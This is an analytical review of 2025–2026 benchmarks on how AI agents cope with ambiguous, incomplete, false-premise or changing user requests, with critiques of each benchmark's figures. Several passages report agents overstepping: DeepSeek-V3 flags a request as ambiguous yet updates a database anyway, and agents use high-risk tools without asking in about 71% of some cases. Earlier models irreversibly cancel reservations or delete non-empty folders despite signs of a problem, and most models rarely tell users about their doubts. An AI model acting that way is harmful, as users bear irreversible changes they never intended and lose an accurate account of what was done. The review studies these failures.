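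The filter gives good reason to think the task is possible, but it runs before the fault is added, so it can't show what the fault did. Bao and colleagues describe their intention faults as "changing user goals". If a rewrite does that, the new request accurately states a new goal, and the old answer key penalises an assistant for fulfilling it. Drift-Bench++ would apply a stricter check to their replacement of "month" with "moon cycle", because it requires an ambiguous word to have two readings with different answers. Zhang and colleagues say they added the verifier because of this gap.

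A task can also pass the filter partly by luck. If three models each solve a task half the time, it has a 50% chance of passing a filter that requires two of the three to succeed, and each model will still fail it half the time afterwards, even with no fault in the request. The data of Pu and colleagues seem to show this effect. They selected software repairs that three models had each solved at least once in three attempts. The same models then scored 88%, 93% and 96% on the undamaged instructions, presumably in fresh attempts, which a fair comparison needs. On the online-tool tasks, the three models used for selection have a baseline of exactly 100% and the two others 87% and 93%, so the selection attempts probably also served as the baseline. This would exaggerate the drop for those three models.

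### What verification costs

Requests that pass these checks often don't sound like something a person would write. A shopper in Drift-Bench++ asks for jeans in "zz-zmblack", which is the catalogue's name for the colour. The text check makes this more likely because it searches for the catalogue's values and may miss a natural paraphrase. Deleting details can also make a request unnatural. One of the office tasks asks the agent to make sure that all values in a spreadsheet are horizontally centred in their cells. After the deletion, it reads "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". Someone who forgot about alignment wouldn't have written that sentence. An agent might ask about it because it is nonsense, but spotting nonsense is not the skill being tested.

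The wording also affects how much harm an omission does. When Pu and colleagues replaced details in the office tasks with vague phrases such as "the file", 173 variants were outcome-critical, compared with 146 when they deleted the details. They suggest that a vague phrase leads the assistant to guess confidently, whereas a gap may be easier to notice.

Model judges bring a different risk. One of the two judges in Drift-Bench++ is the model that wrote the request, so it may well understand its own odd phrasing better than another reader would. For most fault types, the judges also fill in a questionnaire specific to that type. They are told, for instance, that the request may rest on a false assumption and must say which. They can answer that there is none, but two judges given the same hint will agree more easily than two without one. Zhang and colleagues introduced the questionnaires because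 a general form gave unstable results for similar kinds of ambiguity, which suggests that the types are hard to tell apart.

They acknowledge the reliance on models and argue that the text search and code execution limit errors. This is only partly true, because the code executes the edit that the judges report. If both judges misread a request in the same way, the code tests a literal reading that the request doesn't have, and may well approve the request. A direct remedy would be to show people a random sample of the accepted requests, without the true intent or any hint, and ask what they think the user wants.

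Test designs exclude some faults before judging begins. Drift-Bench++ allows vagueness only in conditions whose values can be ordered, such as price. An indirect request must still state every required value, which excludes a shopper who says only that she has a wedding in June and nothing to wear. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, mostly can't be tested this way because neither a list of conditions nor a program can define a good result. Pu and colleagues' method requires only a way to score the outcome, so it is easier to apply to new tasks, but it covers only missing information. An assistant most needs to question a request that contains a false premise or an ambiguous phrase, but these faults can be tested only where someone has already written code that can determine the right answer.

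## How much does task success fall when a single request is faulty?

Once a benchmark has a clear and a faulty version of the same task, a researcher can run an assistant on both and compare the results. An assistant whose success rate falls from 90% to 60% has lost 30 percentage points, or a third of its original success. Bao and colleagues use the relative figure, which they call performance degradation:

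$$PD = 1 - \frac{\text{faulty score}}{\text{clean score}}$$

GPT-5.2 completed 91.0% of the database and operating-system tasks when the request was clear, but only 46.3% when the request left out a required value or added a distracting one (a parameter fault). This is a drop of 44.7 points, or a performance degradation of 49.1% (1 − 46.33/91.00).

Relative drops make it easier to compare assistants that start from different success rates, but they mean little when the starting rate is near zero. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B shows a relative drop of 66% when users leave out details, but it completed only three of 234 tasks with clear requests and one with faulty requests.

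### Agents that could not ask

Bao and colleagues tested seven models on two sets of tasks. In 200 tasks, the agent worked in databases and operating systems, which it could explore before acting. Another 150 tasks required calls to online services, whose inner workings it couldn't inspect. In the condition described here, the agents could not ask the user anything.

On the database and operating-system tasks, the average relative drop was 51% for parameter faults, 46% for faults of expression, 43% for faults of intention and 41% for false premises. On the online services, it was 34% for false premises, 20% for parameter faults, 18% for faults of intention and 7% for faults of expression. These are averages of the seven models' individual drops. Bao and colleagues report 12.6% instead of 7% because they counted three models' improvements as losses, but their other averages are within 1.5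 percentage points of these. Scores varied considerably between trials and between the kinds of task in each group, so the overall fall is better established than the order of the fault types.

Bao and colleagues summarise these results as a drop of about 40%. That figure doesn't fit the relative drops well, which average 45% in the first group and 20% in the second. It is closest to the average drop of 38 points on the database and operating-system tasks.

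### How well could any assistant do?

Such a large fall need not reflect badly on the models. If a table lists two Brazil games and the user is equally likely to mean either, an assistant that can't ask will be right half the time at best. More generally, its average success can't exceed

$$S^{*} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{y} P(y \mid q, r)\right],$$

where *q* is the request, *r* is everything the assistant can look up, and *y* ranges over the results the user might want. A reworded request that still identifies one result leaves this ceiling at 100%, so any drop is the assistant's fault. Missing information can lower the ceiling, and then some of the drop is unavoidable without a question. False information lowers it only if the records can't correct the error. An assistant can look up a booking and see that the passenger has named the wrong airline, but no record will tell it which of two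 cities she confused with the other when she asked for a new flight.

The database results are roughly what we would expect if the faults made some tasks impossible and left the others as easy as before. If a share *u* of the tasks became impossible, the relative drop from the clean score would be about *u* for strong and weak models alike. Averaged over the four families, GPT-5.2 fell from 91% to 51% and the much weaker Llama 4 from 58% to 30%, relative drops of 44% and 47%. Bao and colleagues take this similarity to show that larger models have not overcome their "pragmatic blindness", but it may only show that nearly half of the tasks could no longer be solved without asking. This explanation doesn't fit the results for the online services, where the effect of the same family of faults ranged from a 31% drop to a 10% improvement, depending on the model.

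### Going ahead anyway

An agent that can't work out what the user wants can still decline to act. In one of Bao and colleagues' examples, the user asks DeepSeek-V3 to fill a database column with a "sensible" value where rows are "adequately related". The model flags this as ambiguous but updates the table anyway, on the grounds that two rows have the same number of games played.

Bao and colleagues measured how often this happens on tasks that involve high-risk tools. They counted an agent as safe if it asked an effective question before using such a tool, or never used one. On database and operating-system tasks with a false premise or a parameter fault, agents were unsafe in about 71% of cases. With faults of intention, they were unsafe in a little over 40%. The 70% in the paper's introduction therefore applies to two of the four fault families, in one of the two environments.

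The measure also counts an agent as unsafe if it reads the table, discovers that the user's premise is false and makes the right change, just as if it had guessed. This may not matter much when a value is missing, since often only the user knows it, but it matters a great deal when a premise is false, because checking the records is often the best response. The 70% is a rate of acting without asking, and some of those actions may have been correct.

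### The same request in other words

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tests how much wording matters when the answer is still recoverable, by rewording requests to email assistants without changing what they ask for. A language model made each request indirect, formal, long-winded or emotional, among other styles. A rule-based program added grammatical features of Indian, Singapore, Nigerian or Black South African English. Automatic checks ensured that numbers and key details were preserved, and another model judged whether the new version still asked for exactly the same thing. Two authors independently made the same judgement for 120 rewordings and agreed on every one.

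The tasks were 400 questions about an email archive, 50 conversations from ToolTalk (a benchmark in which an agent uses various office tools) and 90 email tasks from WorkBench (a similar benchmark). With the original wording, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 92.8%, 52.7% and 90.7% respectively. Indirect wording lowered these scores by 3.2, 22.4 and 10.7 points. Formal wording had no clear effect on the email archive questions but lowered the score by 13.9 points on ToolTalk and 12.2 on WorkBench. Casual wording made no significant difference on any of the three sets of tasks.

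The agents mostly failed by doing too little. In WorkBench, GPT-5.6 Terra used no tool on 12.2% of tasks when requests were worded formally, up from 0.4%, which would account for nearly all of the drop in task success. Unwanted changes to the mailbox fell from 8.9% to 4.8% of tasks.

Doing too little is sometimes defensible when a request is indirect. Someone who writes "Tuesday's message from Nadia doesn't need to stay in my inbox" probably wants it deleted, but a careful assistant might confirm that first, and these benchmarks would count the task as a failure. Doing nothing because a request is formal is harder to defend, since the instruction is still explicit.

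Long-winded requests lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's score on the email questions by only 3 points when it used a modern search method. With an older method that matches words, scores fell by an average of 26 points across three models, because the padding stopped the search from finding the right email. A company that saw only the total score might replace the language model when it needed a better search engine.

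The effects of dialect were smaller and less consistent. All four varieties lowered accuracy on the email questions by 2.6 to 3.9 points. Indian English lowered scores by 14.7 points in ToolTalk but had no significant effect in WorkBench. Chen and colleagues applied every dialect feature they could to test a worst case, so the effects should be smaller for real speakers.

Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues tested 14 rewordings on three benchmarks, and about two of those 42 comparisons would look significant by chance alone. Making the requests concise should have been harmless, but it lowered the ToolTalk score by 9 points, so other drops of that size on ToolTalk are somewhat suspect. The drop from indirect wording is too large and too consistent to be chance. It appeared for all three models on both the email questions and ToolTalk, and was significant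 in five of those six cases.

### When details are missing

Yang and colleagues' RUT-Bench tests agents on 234 tasks in 59 small simulated environments, such as clinics, banks and travel agencies. Each task comes with an ideal user and six less helpful ones, who leave out details, add irrelevant information, mention things that don't exist, interrupt themselves with other goals, contradict themselves or lose their temper. To succeed, an agent must take all the required actions in a permitted order and reach the right final state. Even with an ideal user, the best of the 19 models, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded only 44.9% of the time.

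Missing details lowered task success the most for 17 of the 19 models. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 44.0% to 24.8% when details were missing, a drop of 19 points, or 44% in relative terms. Hostility lowered it by 7 points and irrelevant information by 6. Missing details were also the most common problem when Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label 1,000 WildChat conversations.

Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in task success to the models' failure to infer what users left unsaid. They had a language model check that everything an agent needed could still be inferred from the current message or earlier ones. If that check worked, it was still possible to complete every task, and the whole drop comes from the assistants' errors.

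Some of the faulty tasks may have been impossible to solve. The conversations contain 1.69 user messages on average, so at least 31% have only one, which leaves the agent no earlier message from which to infer a missing detail. The model that rewrote the requests was told to drop essential information such as times, places and identities. The model that checked them could see the full task, so it may have overestimated what an agent could infer without it. Yang and colleagues also wrote the users' messages in advance, so an agent that asked a question would apparently not get a proper answer. Some of the 19-point drop is probably due to unsolvable tasks, but finding out how much would require solving the faulty tasks by hand.

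Software tasks raise the same difficulty, because an agent may find the missing details in the code. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) uses 500 reports of problems in real software. In one setting the agent gets the full report, and in another it gets only a summary and can't ask about it. The difference in success measures how much worse that agent does with only the summary, but not how much of the missing information no agent could recover. A better agent might work out the missing details from the code, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did in some of Pu and colleagues' software repair tasks that GPT-5.2 never solved.

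*Ambig-SWE* has a third setting, in which the agent can question a simulated user who knows the full report and which files need changing. The models asked questions only when the prompt told them to. An agent that asks may learn more than one given the full report at the start, so success with the full report isn't strictly an upper limit for this setting.

### Faulty users and faulty tools

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models after adding noise to the information agents receive from users and tools. The tasks were samples from τ²-bench and from VitaBench, which includes deliveries and in-store services. User noise consists of ambiguous or contradictory instructions, irrelevant information, changes of topic and attempts to probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. Tool noise consists of failures and incomplete, wrong, misleading or bloated results. The researchers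 repeatedly revised the instructions for generating noise to reduce the performance of o3, a strong model, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, so the benchmark is closer to a stress test than to a sample of ordinary users.

The paper's headline figure is an average drop of 20.8%, which matches its data only as a relative drop, not as percentage points. The figure combines user noise with tool noise and includes search tasks that had no user. In the main results, average success on τ²-bench fell from 64% to 56% with user noise (a relative drop of 11%) and to 42% with tool noise (34%). On VitaBench, it fell from 41% to 33% with user noise (19%) and to 32% with tool noise (23%). User noise lowered success by 7 or 8 points on both benchmarks, and the relative drop was larger on VitaBench mainly because the models started from a lower score.

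Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between user noise and tool noise to what the model can recover. It can often repair a badly worded instruction from general knowledge, but if a tool fails, it has no other source for the facts it needs. This is similar to the explanation based on the ceiling. The small effect of user noise is probably also due to the simulated customer in τ²-bench, who can supply a missing detail when asked. Bao and colleagues' agents had no such help.

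It is less clear which kind of user noise is worst. Wang and colleagues say that contradictions do the most damage and ambiguity does little, but their results vary by domain. For in-store services, contradictions had the largest effect on 16 of 17 models, but in retail, ambiguity had the largest effect on all 17. GPT-5.2's success rate in retail fell from 73% to 55% with ambiguous instructions and to 59% with contradictory ones.

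Some of the detailed scores are odd. In the airline domain, every model scored exactly the same with probing questions as without them. In deliveries, o3 improved from 39% to 56% when users added irrelevant information. The airline scores are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests twelve tasks with four attempts each. With so few tasks, results for one model and one fault can't be precise.

Wang and colleagues also report that models which reason at length before acting tend to be less robust, because they treat noise as a clue and reason from it. The paper's main results for user noise don't show this. On τ²-bench, the reasoning models lost 10% of their success on average and the other models lost 12%. On VitaBench, the losses were 17% and 21%.

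### Is missing information worse than awkward wording?

The experiments only partly support the prediction that task success falls slightly when the answer can still be recovered from a faulty request and sharply when it can't. That prediction assumes that only the highest success rate the request allows matters.

| Fault | Can the agent still work out the answer? | Model and tasks | Clean to faulty score | Drop in points | Relative drop |
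|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant information (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | GPT-5.4, RUT-Bench | 44.0% to 38.5% | 5.6 | 13% |
| Hostility (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | GPT-5.4, RUT-Bench | 44.0% to 37.2% | 6.9 | 16% |
| Formal wording (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | GPT-5.6 Terra, WorkBench | 90.7% to about 79% | 12.2 | 13% |
| Indirect wording (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, if it recognises a request | GPT-5.6 Terra, ToolTalk | 52.7% to about 30% | 22.4 | 43% |
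| Mixed user noise (Wang and colleagues) | Mostly, by asking | GPT-5.2, τ²-bench | 81% to 72% | 9 | 11% |
| Missing details (Yang and colleagues) | Disputed | GPT-5.4, RUT-Bench | 44.0% to 24.8% | 19.2 | 44% |
| Missing or distracting values (Bao and colleagues) | Often not | GPT-5.2, databases and operating systems | 91.0% to 46.3% | 44.7 | 49% |

Missing details reduce task success about three times as much as bad temper or irrelevant information in RUT-Bench, which uses the same tasks and model throughout. This is the cleanest comparison available, and it fits the distinction. Comparisons between rows from different benchmarks are much weaker because the tasks, models and rules for success all differ.

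Unlike the other faults, indirect wording removes no information. Yet it reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's task success by as large a proportion as missing details reduced GPT-5.4's. The size of a drop therefore doesn't indicate whether a request lacked information or the assistant misread it. The distinction matters because developers can train an assistant to understand hints, but not to know a budget that the user never mentioned.

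The effect of contradictions is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues add conflicting conditions to a request but still score the agent against the original task. GPT-5.4's success rate fell by only 4 points, presumably because it mostly ignored the conflict and did what the user had first wanted. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 9 points. The success rate doesn't show whether Claude was more easily confused or more often declined to act on an impossible request, which many users would prefer.

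### When the records contradict the user

A request can be faulty even if no word is wrong or missing. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" is ambiguous if the airline has two reservations in that name instead of one. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept requests like this unchanged and varied the records and what the agent's search showed of them. They used 16 tasks, each with an action that the agent could not undo. When two records matched, the agent should not have acted on the request alone, and they measured how often it did. They tested 36 earlier models and three of the newest, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

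| What the search returned | Earlier models that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The earlier models often cancelled a reservation even when the search result gave a count of two, and most could report that count when asked. The newest models always opened the second reservation and then never cancelled either. They almost always cancelled when only one reservation existed, so general caution doesn't explain the difference. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an older model, from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second reservation rose from under 10% to over 90%.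 At high effort, it acted wrongly in under 5% of runs.

In another 16 tasks, the user asked for an action such as deleting a folder and said the folder was empty, when the record showed one item in it. Zhao and colleagues report averages for the 27 earlier models that reliably acted when the folder really was empty. These models deleted the non-empty folder in 28% of runs when the user said it was empty, compared with 67% when the user said nothing about its contents. The false statement made them more careful, apparently because it gave them something to check. The newest models never acted on such a claim.

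A false claim about a different record had the opposite effect. When the user said there was only one reservation for Sophia Silva but the search counted two, the share of runs in which the earlier models acted rose from 65% to 78%, averaged over the 18 models that reliably acted when there was one match. The false claim about the folder concerns the thing the agent is about to delete, whereas the second reservation is out of view until the agent opens it. "False premise" may therefore be too broad a category to have a typical effect on success.

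Acting despite a doubt can be acceptable if the agent tells the user in time to reverse the action. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 13 earlier models by making the action reversible. Twelve of the models acted when the search count included a second match, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the newest models hold back when the records reveal a problem. Holding back doesn't complete the task, so their results don't show that these models handle faulty requests in general. The figures from Bao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues may well be too pessimistic for current models, since the newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.2 in the first two studies and GPT-5.4 in the third. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, lost more points to indirect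 wording in ToolTalk than the two weaker ones, although GPT-5.4 mini lost a larger share of its score (53% against 43%). Neither measure suggests that scoring higher on clear requests makes a model robust.

No improvement in the model will help if the search returns one of two reservations and gives no sign of the other. Zhao and colleagues prove a simple bound for this case. Let *A* be the event that the agent acts before it asks anything, and let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the probabilities when one record matches and when two do. Then

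$$|P_1(A) - P_2(A)| \le d,$$

where *d* measures how differently the agent's lookups turn out in the two situations (the total variation distance, which is 0 if they look the same and 1 if they never do). If *d* is 0, an agent that cancels single reservations without a question will cancel one of two just as often.

Zhao and colleagues also created this situation in the retail tasks of τ-bench by adding a second customer with the same name and postal code. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The customer had made no mistake, and her request had been adequate before the second customer was added. They then changed the lookup to return an account only if the street also matched, which brought task completion nearly back to its level with one customer, provided that the customer knew the street on file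 and gave it truthfully.

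## What happens when users reveal their wishes piece by piece or change their minds?

In most of the experiments so far, the fault was in a single request. A series of messages can also cause problems, even if each one is accurate when the user writes it. She may mention her requirements one at a time, so that her request stays underspecified until the last message, or she may change what she wants during the conversation, which is an intent shift. In both cases, the assistant has to use the whole conversation to work out what she wants now.

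### A snowball problem in five messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied gradual disclosure with tasks from existing benchmarks. In one school arithmetic problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The researchers split the problem into five messages. The simulated user first asks, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then reveals the opponent (his sister), the hourly output, the target and the melting, one message at a time.

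The experiment had three conditions. In the full condition, the assistant gets the original problem in one message, which shows whether it can solve the problem at all. In the concatenated condition, it gets the problem split into five pieces, listed in one message. Scores would fall here if splitting the problem had lost information or garbled the wording. In the piece-by-piece condition, the same pieces arrive over several messages, so any further drop comes from the conversation.

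A small language model plays the user and reveals whichever piece best fits the conversation. If the assistant asks about melting, the next piece will usually be about melting, but the pieces arrive even if it asks nothing. Nobody tells the assistant that more information will follow. The scoring is lenient toward early guesses, because a conversation counts as a success if any attempt is correct. On the snowball problem, an assistant can make five attempts when the information arrives piece by piece, but only one in the other conditions.

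Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 instructions, running each instruction ten times per condition. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and tool calls, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables, and summarizing sets of about twenty documents. When the pieces of an instruction came one at a time, models kept on average 61% of the score they got with the full instruction. They kept 95% when the pieces came together in a list, so rewording explains little of the loss.

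The paper gives three different figures for the size of this loss. The abstract reports an average drop of 39%, which is a relative drop averaged over tasks and models. This is the only figure that can be checked against the published scores, and they confirm it. The introduction reports a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points, or a relative drop of only 28%. No overall average of the published scores gives that pair. Across all models and tasks, the scores average about 67% in the full condition and 40% piece by piece, a fall of 27 points. The introduction's pair looks more like a strong model's result on arithmetic alone, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 90.2% to 64.3%. A figure caption gives 35%, which is close to the relative drop of several of the stronger models, but the paper doesn't explain the calculation.

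### Less able or less reliable?

An average can fall because an assistant does somewhat worse every time, or because it does very badly some of the time. Laban and colleagues separate these with two measures. If *S* is the set of scores from ten runs on one instruction, then

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S),$$

where *P*₉₀ and *P*₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude is roughly the score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one.

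Suppose an assistant scores 90 in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction, so its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 0. When the instruction comes in pieces, its average falls to 60. If it scored 60 every time, its aptitude would fall to 60 and its unreliability would stay at 0. If it scored 90 in five runs and 30 in the other five, its aptitude would still be 90, but its unreliability would be 60.

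The models' aptitude fell by 16% on average, while their unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models can still do the tasks but "get lost" in some conversations and don't recover.

This is probably right, though the two measures exaggerate it. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, so every run on them scores 0 or 100. With ten runs per instruction and percentiles calculated the usual way, a model has an aptitude of 100 on any instruction it solves at least twice, and an unreliability of 100 on any it solves between two and eight times. If a model went from eight successes to two, its average score would fall by 60 points, but neither measure would change. The small loss of aptitude therefore shows only that models still solved most instructions at least occasionally.

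Some of the variation might also come from the simulated user, which words the pieces differently each time. Laban and colleagues checked this by setting both the user and GPT-4o to be as predictable as possible. This cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it got the full instruction at once, but unreliability stayed around 30 when the instruction came in pieces. Tiny differences early in a conversation apparently grow as it continues.

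### Why a reminder only half works

Jay's first message doesn't contain enough information to answer, but an assistant might assume typical numbers and answer anyway. Those assumptions then stay in the conversation alongside the facts Jay gives later. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, built on their own wrong answers, neglected messages from the middle of the conversation, and wrote long replies that introduced more assumptions. Models that reason before replying did no better, and their replies were about a third longer, which may have made things worse.

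The researchers acknowledge that giving one requirement per message is an unnatural way to talk, so they split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested two versions of GPT-4o. Both became much less reliable even when an instruction was split into just two. This makes the result more relevant to ordinary users, who often write a nearly complete request and then remember one more thing.

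Reminding the models of earlier messages only partly fixes the problem, so forgetting can't be the whole cause. In another condition, the user ended the conversation by repeating all the pieces in one message. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it had scored 90.9% when it got the same list with no conversation before it. The remaining 14 points must come from the earlier exchange, including the model's own attempts. If so, a user whose conversation has gone wrong should do better by starting a new one with the complete request than by adding another correction.

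### Do newer models still get lost?

The models in that experiment are now old. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), partly repeats it with 414 of the same tasks, covering code, database queries, tool calls and arithmetic. Its eight main models include GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Their average accuracy fell from 91.7% when the user stated the task in one message to 55.4% when she revealed it in pieces, a drop of 36 points, or 40% in relative terms. On the same four kinds of task, the accuracy of Laban and colleagues' models fell from about 84% to 49%, or 35 points.

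Newer models thus start with higher scores but seem to lose just as much. The comparison isn't exact, because Chen, Chen and colleagues score only the assistant's last reply, which is stricter, and their eight models include two small older ones. But Claude Sonnet 5's own score also fell by 34 points, from 95% to 61%.

The results for each kind of task are much less uniform. On code, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%. On database queries, seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% when instructions came piece by piece, although they differ greatly in ability. On tool calls, the best score in conversation (56%) went to Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the eight with complete instructions. Something other than skill may be limiting the scores on these two tasks. For example, a model may have written the correct query or tool call earlier and not repeated it in its last reply. Gradual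 disclosure clearly still causes failures in 2026 models, but the 36 points may include some results that a user would not regard as failures.

### Two bags or four?

Chen, Chen and colleagues' benchmark mainly tests what happens when the user considers a change. In one arithmetic task, she is buying four bags for a total of $300. Partway through, she suggests buying two instead. The right answer is $150 if she then accepts the change and still $300 if she rejects it. In another condition, she uses two messages to clarify the number of bags without suggesting any change. The researchers also put the same proposals and decisions into a single message after the complete task.

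| What the user does | Accuracy, one message | Accuracy, several messages |
|---|---|---|
| States the task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Clarifies a requirement, with no change | Not tested | 51.0% |
| Proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Models solved 90.9% of the changed tasks when the user stated the new version directly, so the changes did not make the tasks themselves harder. Scores fell by 5.7 points after an accepted change in a single message and by 7.5 points after a rejected one because the models had to work out which version held. Any human reader would know which one did, and the message contains everything the assistant needs, so these failures are the assistant's fault.

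Rejecting a change does more harm than accepting it, which is strange because the user ends up wanting what she wanted at the start. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that the new errors often contained the rejected or replaced value, and suggest that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as if it applied.

In longer conversations, it is harder to separate the effect of a change from the effect of talking more. An accepted change lowers scores by 5.6 points compared with uninterrupted disclosure, but by only 1.1 points compared with harmless clarification. A rejected change lowers them by 8.1 points and 3.6 points, respectively. Harmless clarification is itself an unstable baseline. In the code tasks, the requirement under discussion is the name of a function, and a program with the wrong name presumably fails its tests even if it is otherwise correct. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to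 58% on code when the user clarified this requirement, but stayed at 88% when the user changed it. Code results like this, from three of the eight models, account for more than half of the average loss from clarification. I would therefore put more weight on the single-message results.

### Contradicting oneself without a change of mind

The rejected proposal is also the closest of these conditions to a user who contradicts herself while wanting the same thing throughout. It is an easy case because she says outright which version holds, unlike the keyboard customer who asks for "clicky" switches and later for "quiet" ones.

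To test such a case, a researcher could write two conversations with identical words, one in which the customer changed her mind and one in which she made a slip. If the two are equally common, an assistant that doesn't ask which she meant will be right half the time at best, whatever rule it follows. If a benchmark contains only real changes of mind, an assistant that always follows the latest instruction will score well, and the benchmark won't show that it fails when the customer makes a slip. The contradictory users of Yang and colleagues, described earlier, help somewhat because the assistant is still judged against the original task, but their conflicting conditions are not paired with real changes of mind in the same words.

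### More changes, lower scores

*When Users Change Their Minds*, by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark in which the user makes more changes. (A different team made Drift-Bench++.) The simulated user builds up a task over many messages, replacing some values and withdrawing some requirements. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade, so ignoring the retraction lowers the score. At the end, the user asks for the answer without restating what she wants.

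When users made few changes, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a mean score of 0.476 out of 1 on 627 tasks. When they made many, it scored 0.384, which is 19% lower. Conversations with many changes contained an average of 2.2 replaced values instead of about 1, and 2.5 withdrawn requirements instead of 0.6. They were also almost three times as long, averaging 37 turns instead of 13, so the drop can't be attributed to outdated information alone.

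Eight models then attempted 125 of the tasks, and here only answers with full marks counted as successes. The models succeeded on 58% to 64% of tasks when the final task came in a single message, but on 18% to 26% when there were many changes. GPT-5.4, for example, fell from 60.8% to 22.4%. The single-message scores are low mostly because of the scoring rule. A third of the tasks are captions and summaries, graded on a continuous scale on which full marks are presumably rare. This makes the practical maximum about 66%, and the single-message scores are close to it.

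To rule out length as the explanation, Zhang, Cao and colleagues gave one model the whole task in the first message, followed by messages confirming that nothing had changed. It scored 0.734, close to the 0.778 it scored with a single message and far above the 0.469 it scored in equally long conversations with changes. Extra messages alone therefore did little harm, but the changes may not account for all the remaining harm, because the control also removes gradual disclosure. In the ordinary IntentFlux conversations, the user adds requirements as well as changing them, so a model could get lost in the way Laban and colleagues describe even if the user never changed her mind.

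The comparison by Chen, Chen and colleagues separates the effects of gradual disclosure and changes of mind. Gradual disclosure lowered scores by 36 points, and an accepted change lowered them by about 6 more. The IntentFlux results are compatible with a similar split. However, the three papers all draw on the same collections of source tasks, so they are not independent evidence. A change of mind may also matter much more when the assistant acts during the conversation.

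Errors in IntentFlux also varied by task and by type of change. Arithmetic and code scores fell sharply as changes accumulated, but scores on tool calls rose slightly, from 0.657 to 0.705. When the user withdrew a requirement, agents often correctly left it out of the final answer. In tool calls, a common error with replaced values was to put the new value in the wrong place. An agent that does this has noticed the change but misapplied it, rather than following the old request.

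### Telling the assistant the final answer to "what do I want?"

Working out what the user currently wants is only part of the difficulty. In tests by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.367 on conversations with a moderate number of changes and 0.778 when it received the task in one message. Giving the model a correct list of the user's final requirements before its final answer in those conversations raised its score to 0.549, closing only 44% of the gap.

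In Laban and colleagues' experiment, which used different models and involved no changes of mind, a reminder closed about half of the gap for GPT-4o. Both results suggest that an old conversation interferes with a task even when the assistant has a correct and recent statement of it. Neither experiment shows how. The assistant's own earlier answers are an obvious possible cause, and a researcher could test this by deleting them and keeping the user's messages.

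Shortening the conversation doesn't reliably help. Two existing tools that summarise or compress earlier messages scored 0.354 and 0.392, compared with 0.367 without them. A summary can keep both the old value and the new one without indicating which is current. Zhang, Cao and colleagues' tool keeps a running list of current requirements and removes anything that depended on a withdrawn one. It scored 0.467, but in a separate comparison they could not show that it beat a plain recap using the same amount of computation.

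They also found that, in a test with live tools, the agent's partial-credit score was 0.103 lower when the user had changed her mind during the conversation. The gap disappeared when the simulated user restated her final wishes before ending the conversation. Benchmark designers could easily miss the effect, because simulated users tend to summarise, and a summary at the end gives the assistant the information it was supposed to work out. The share of tasks that the agent completed in full didn't change in either case, so the evidence from live tools is weaker than the evidence from conversations that end in a written answer.

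Training may reduce these losses. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained four smaller models to answer a conversation as they would if the current task were stated in full. This raised average accuracy by 10.8 points.

### Changes that nobody announces

The users in these tests say what they have changed. According to Zhang and colleagues, users also do this in InterruptBench, a 2026 benchmark in which they revise or retract requests while an agent navigates websites. In Zhang and colleagues' own Drift-Bench++, the program that stores the simulated customer's intent replaces that intent without announcing the change.

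Each customer has a patience budget, which starts at 10 points for the default customer. A question uses 2 points and a rejected proposal uses 4, while searching the shop or looking up an order uses none. When too few points remain for another question or rejection, the assistant has to submit a final answer.

The default customer changes her mind at most once. The change can come as early as the assistant's first question or proposal, and it then has a 60% chance of happening. A question can also trigger it, because a shopper who is asked about the colour may reconsider it. Such a change uses up the one scheduled change, so asking questions doesn't increase the number of changes an assistant faces. The program chooses among adding a requirement (25%), dropping one (25%), changing a value (30%) and switching to another task (20%), with adjustments if some of these are impossible. It then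 picks a new intent that it has already checked can be fulfilled.

The customer may change her mind just after answering the assistant's question or just before judging its proposal. For example, a shopper might answer that she wants black jeans, silently come to prefer grey ones, and then turn down the black jeans the assistant offers.

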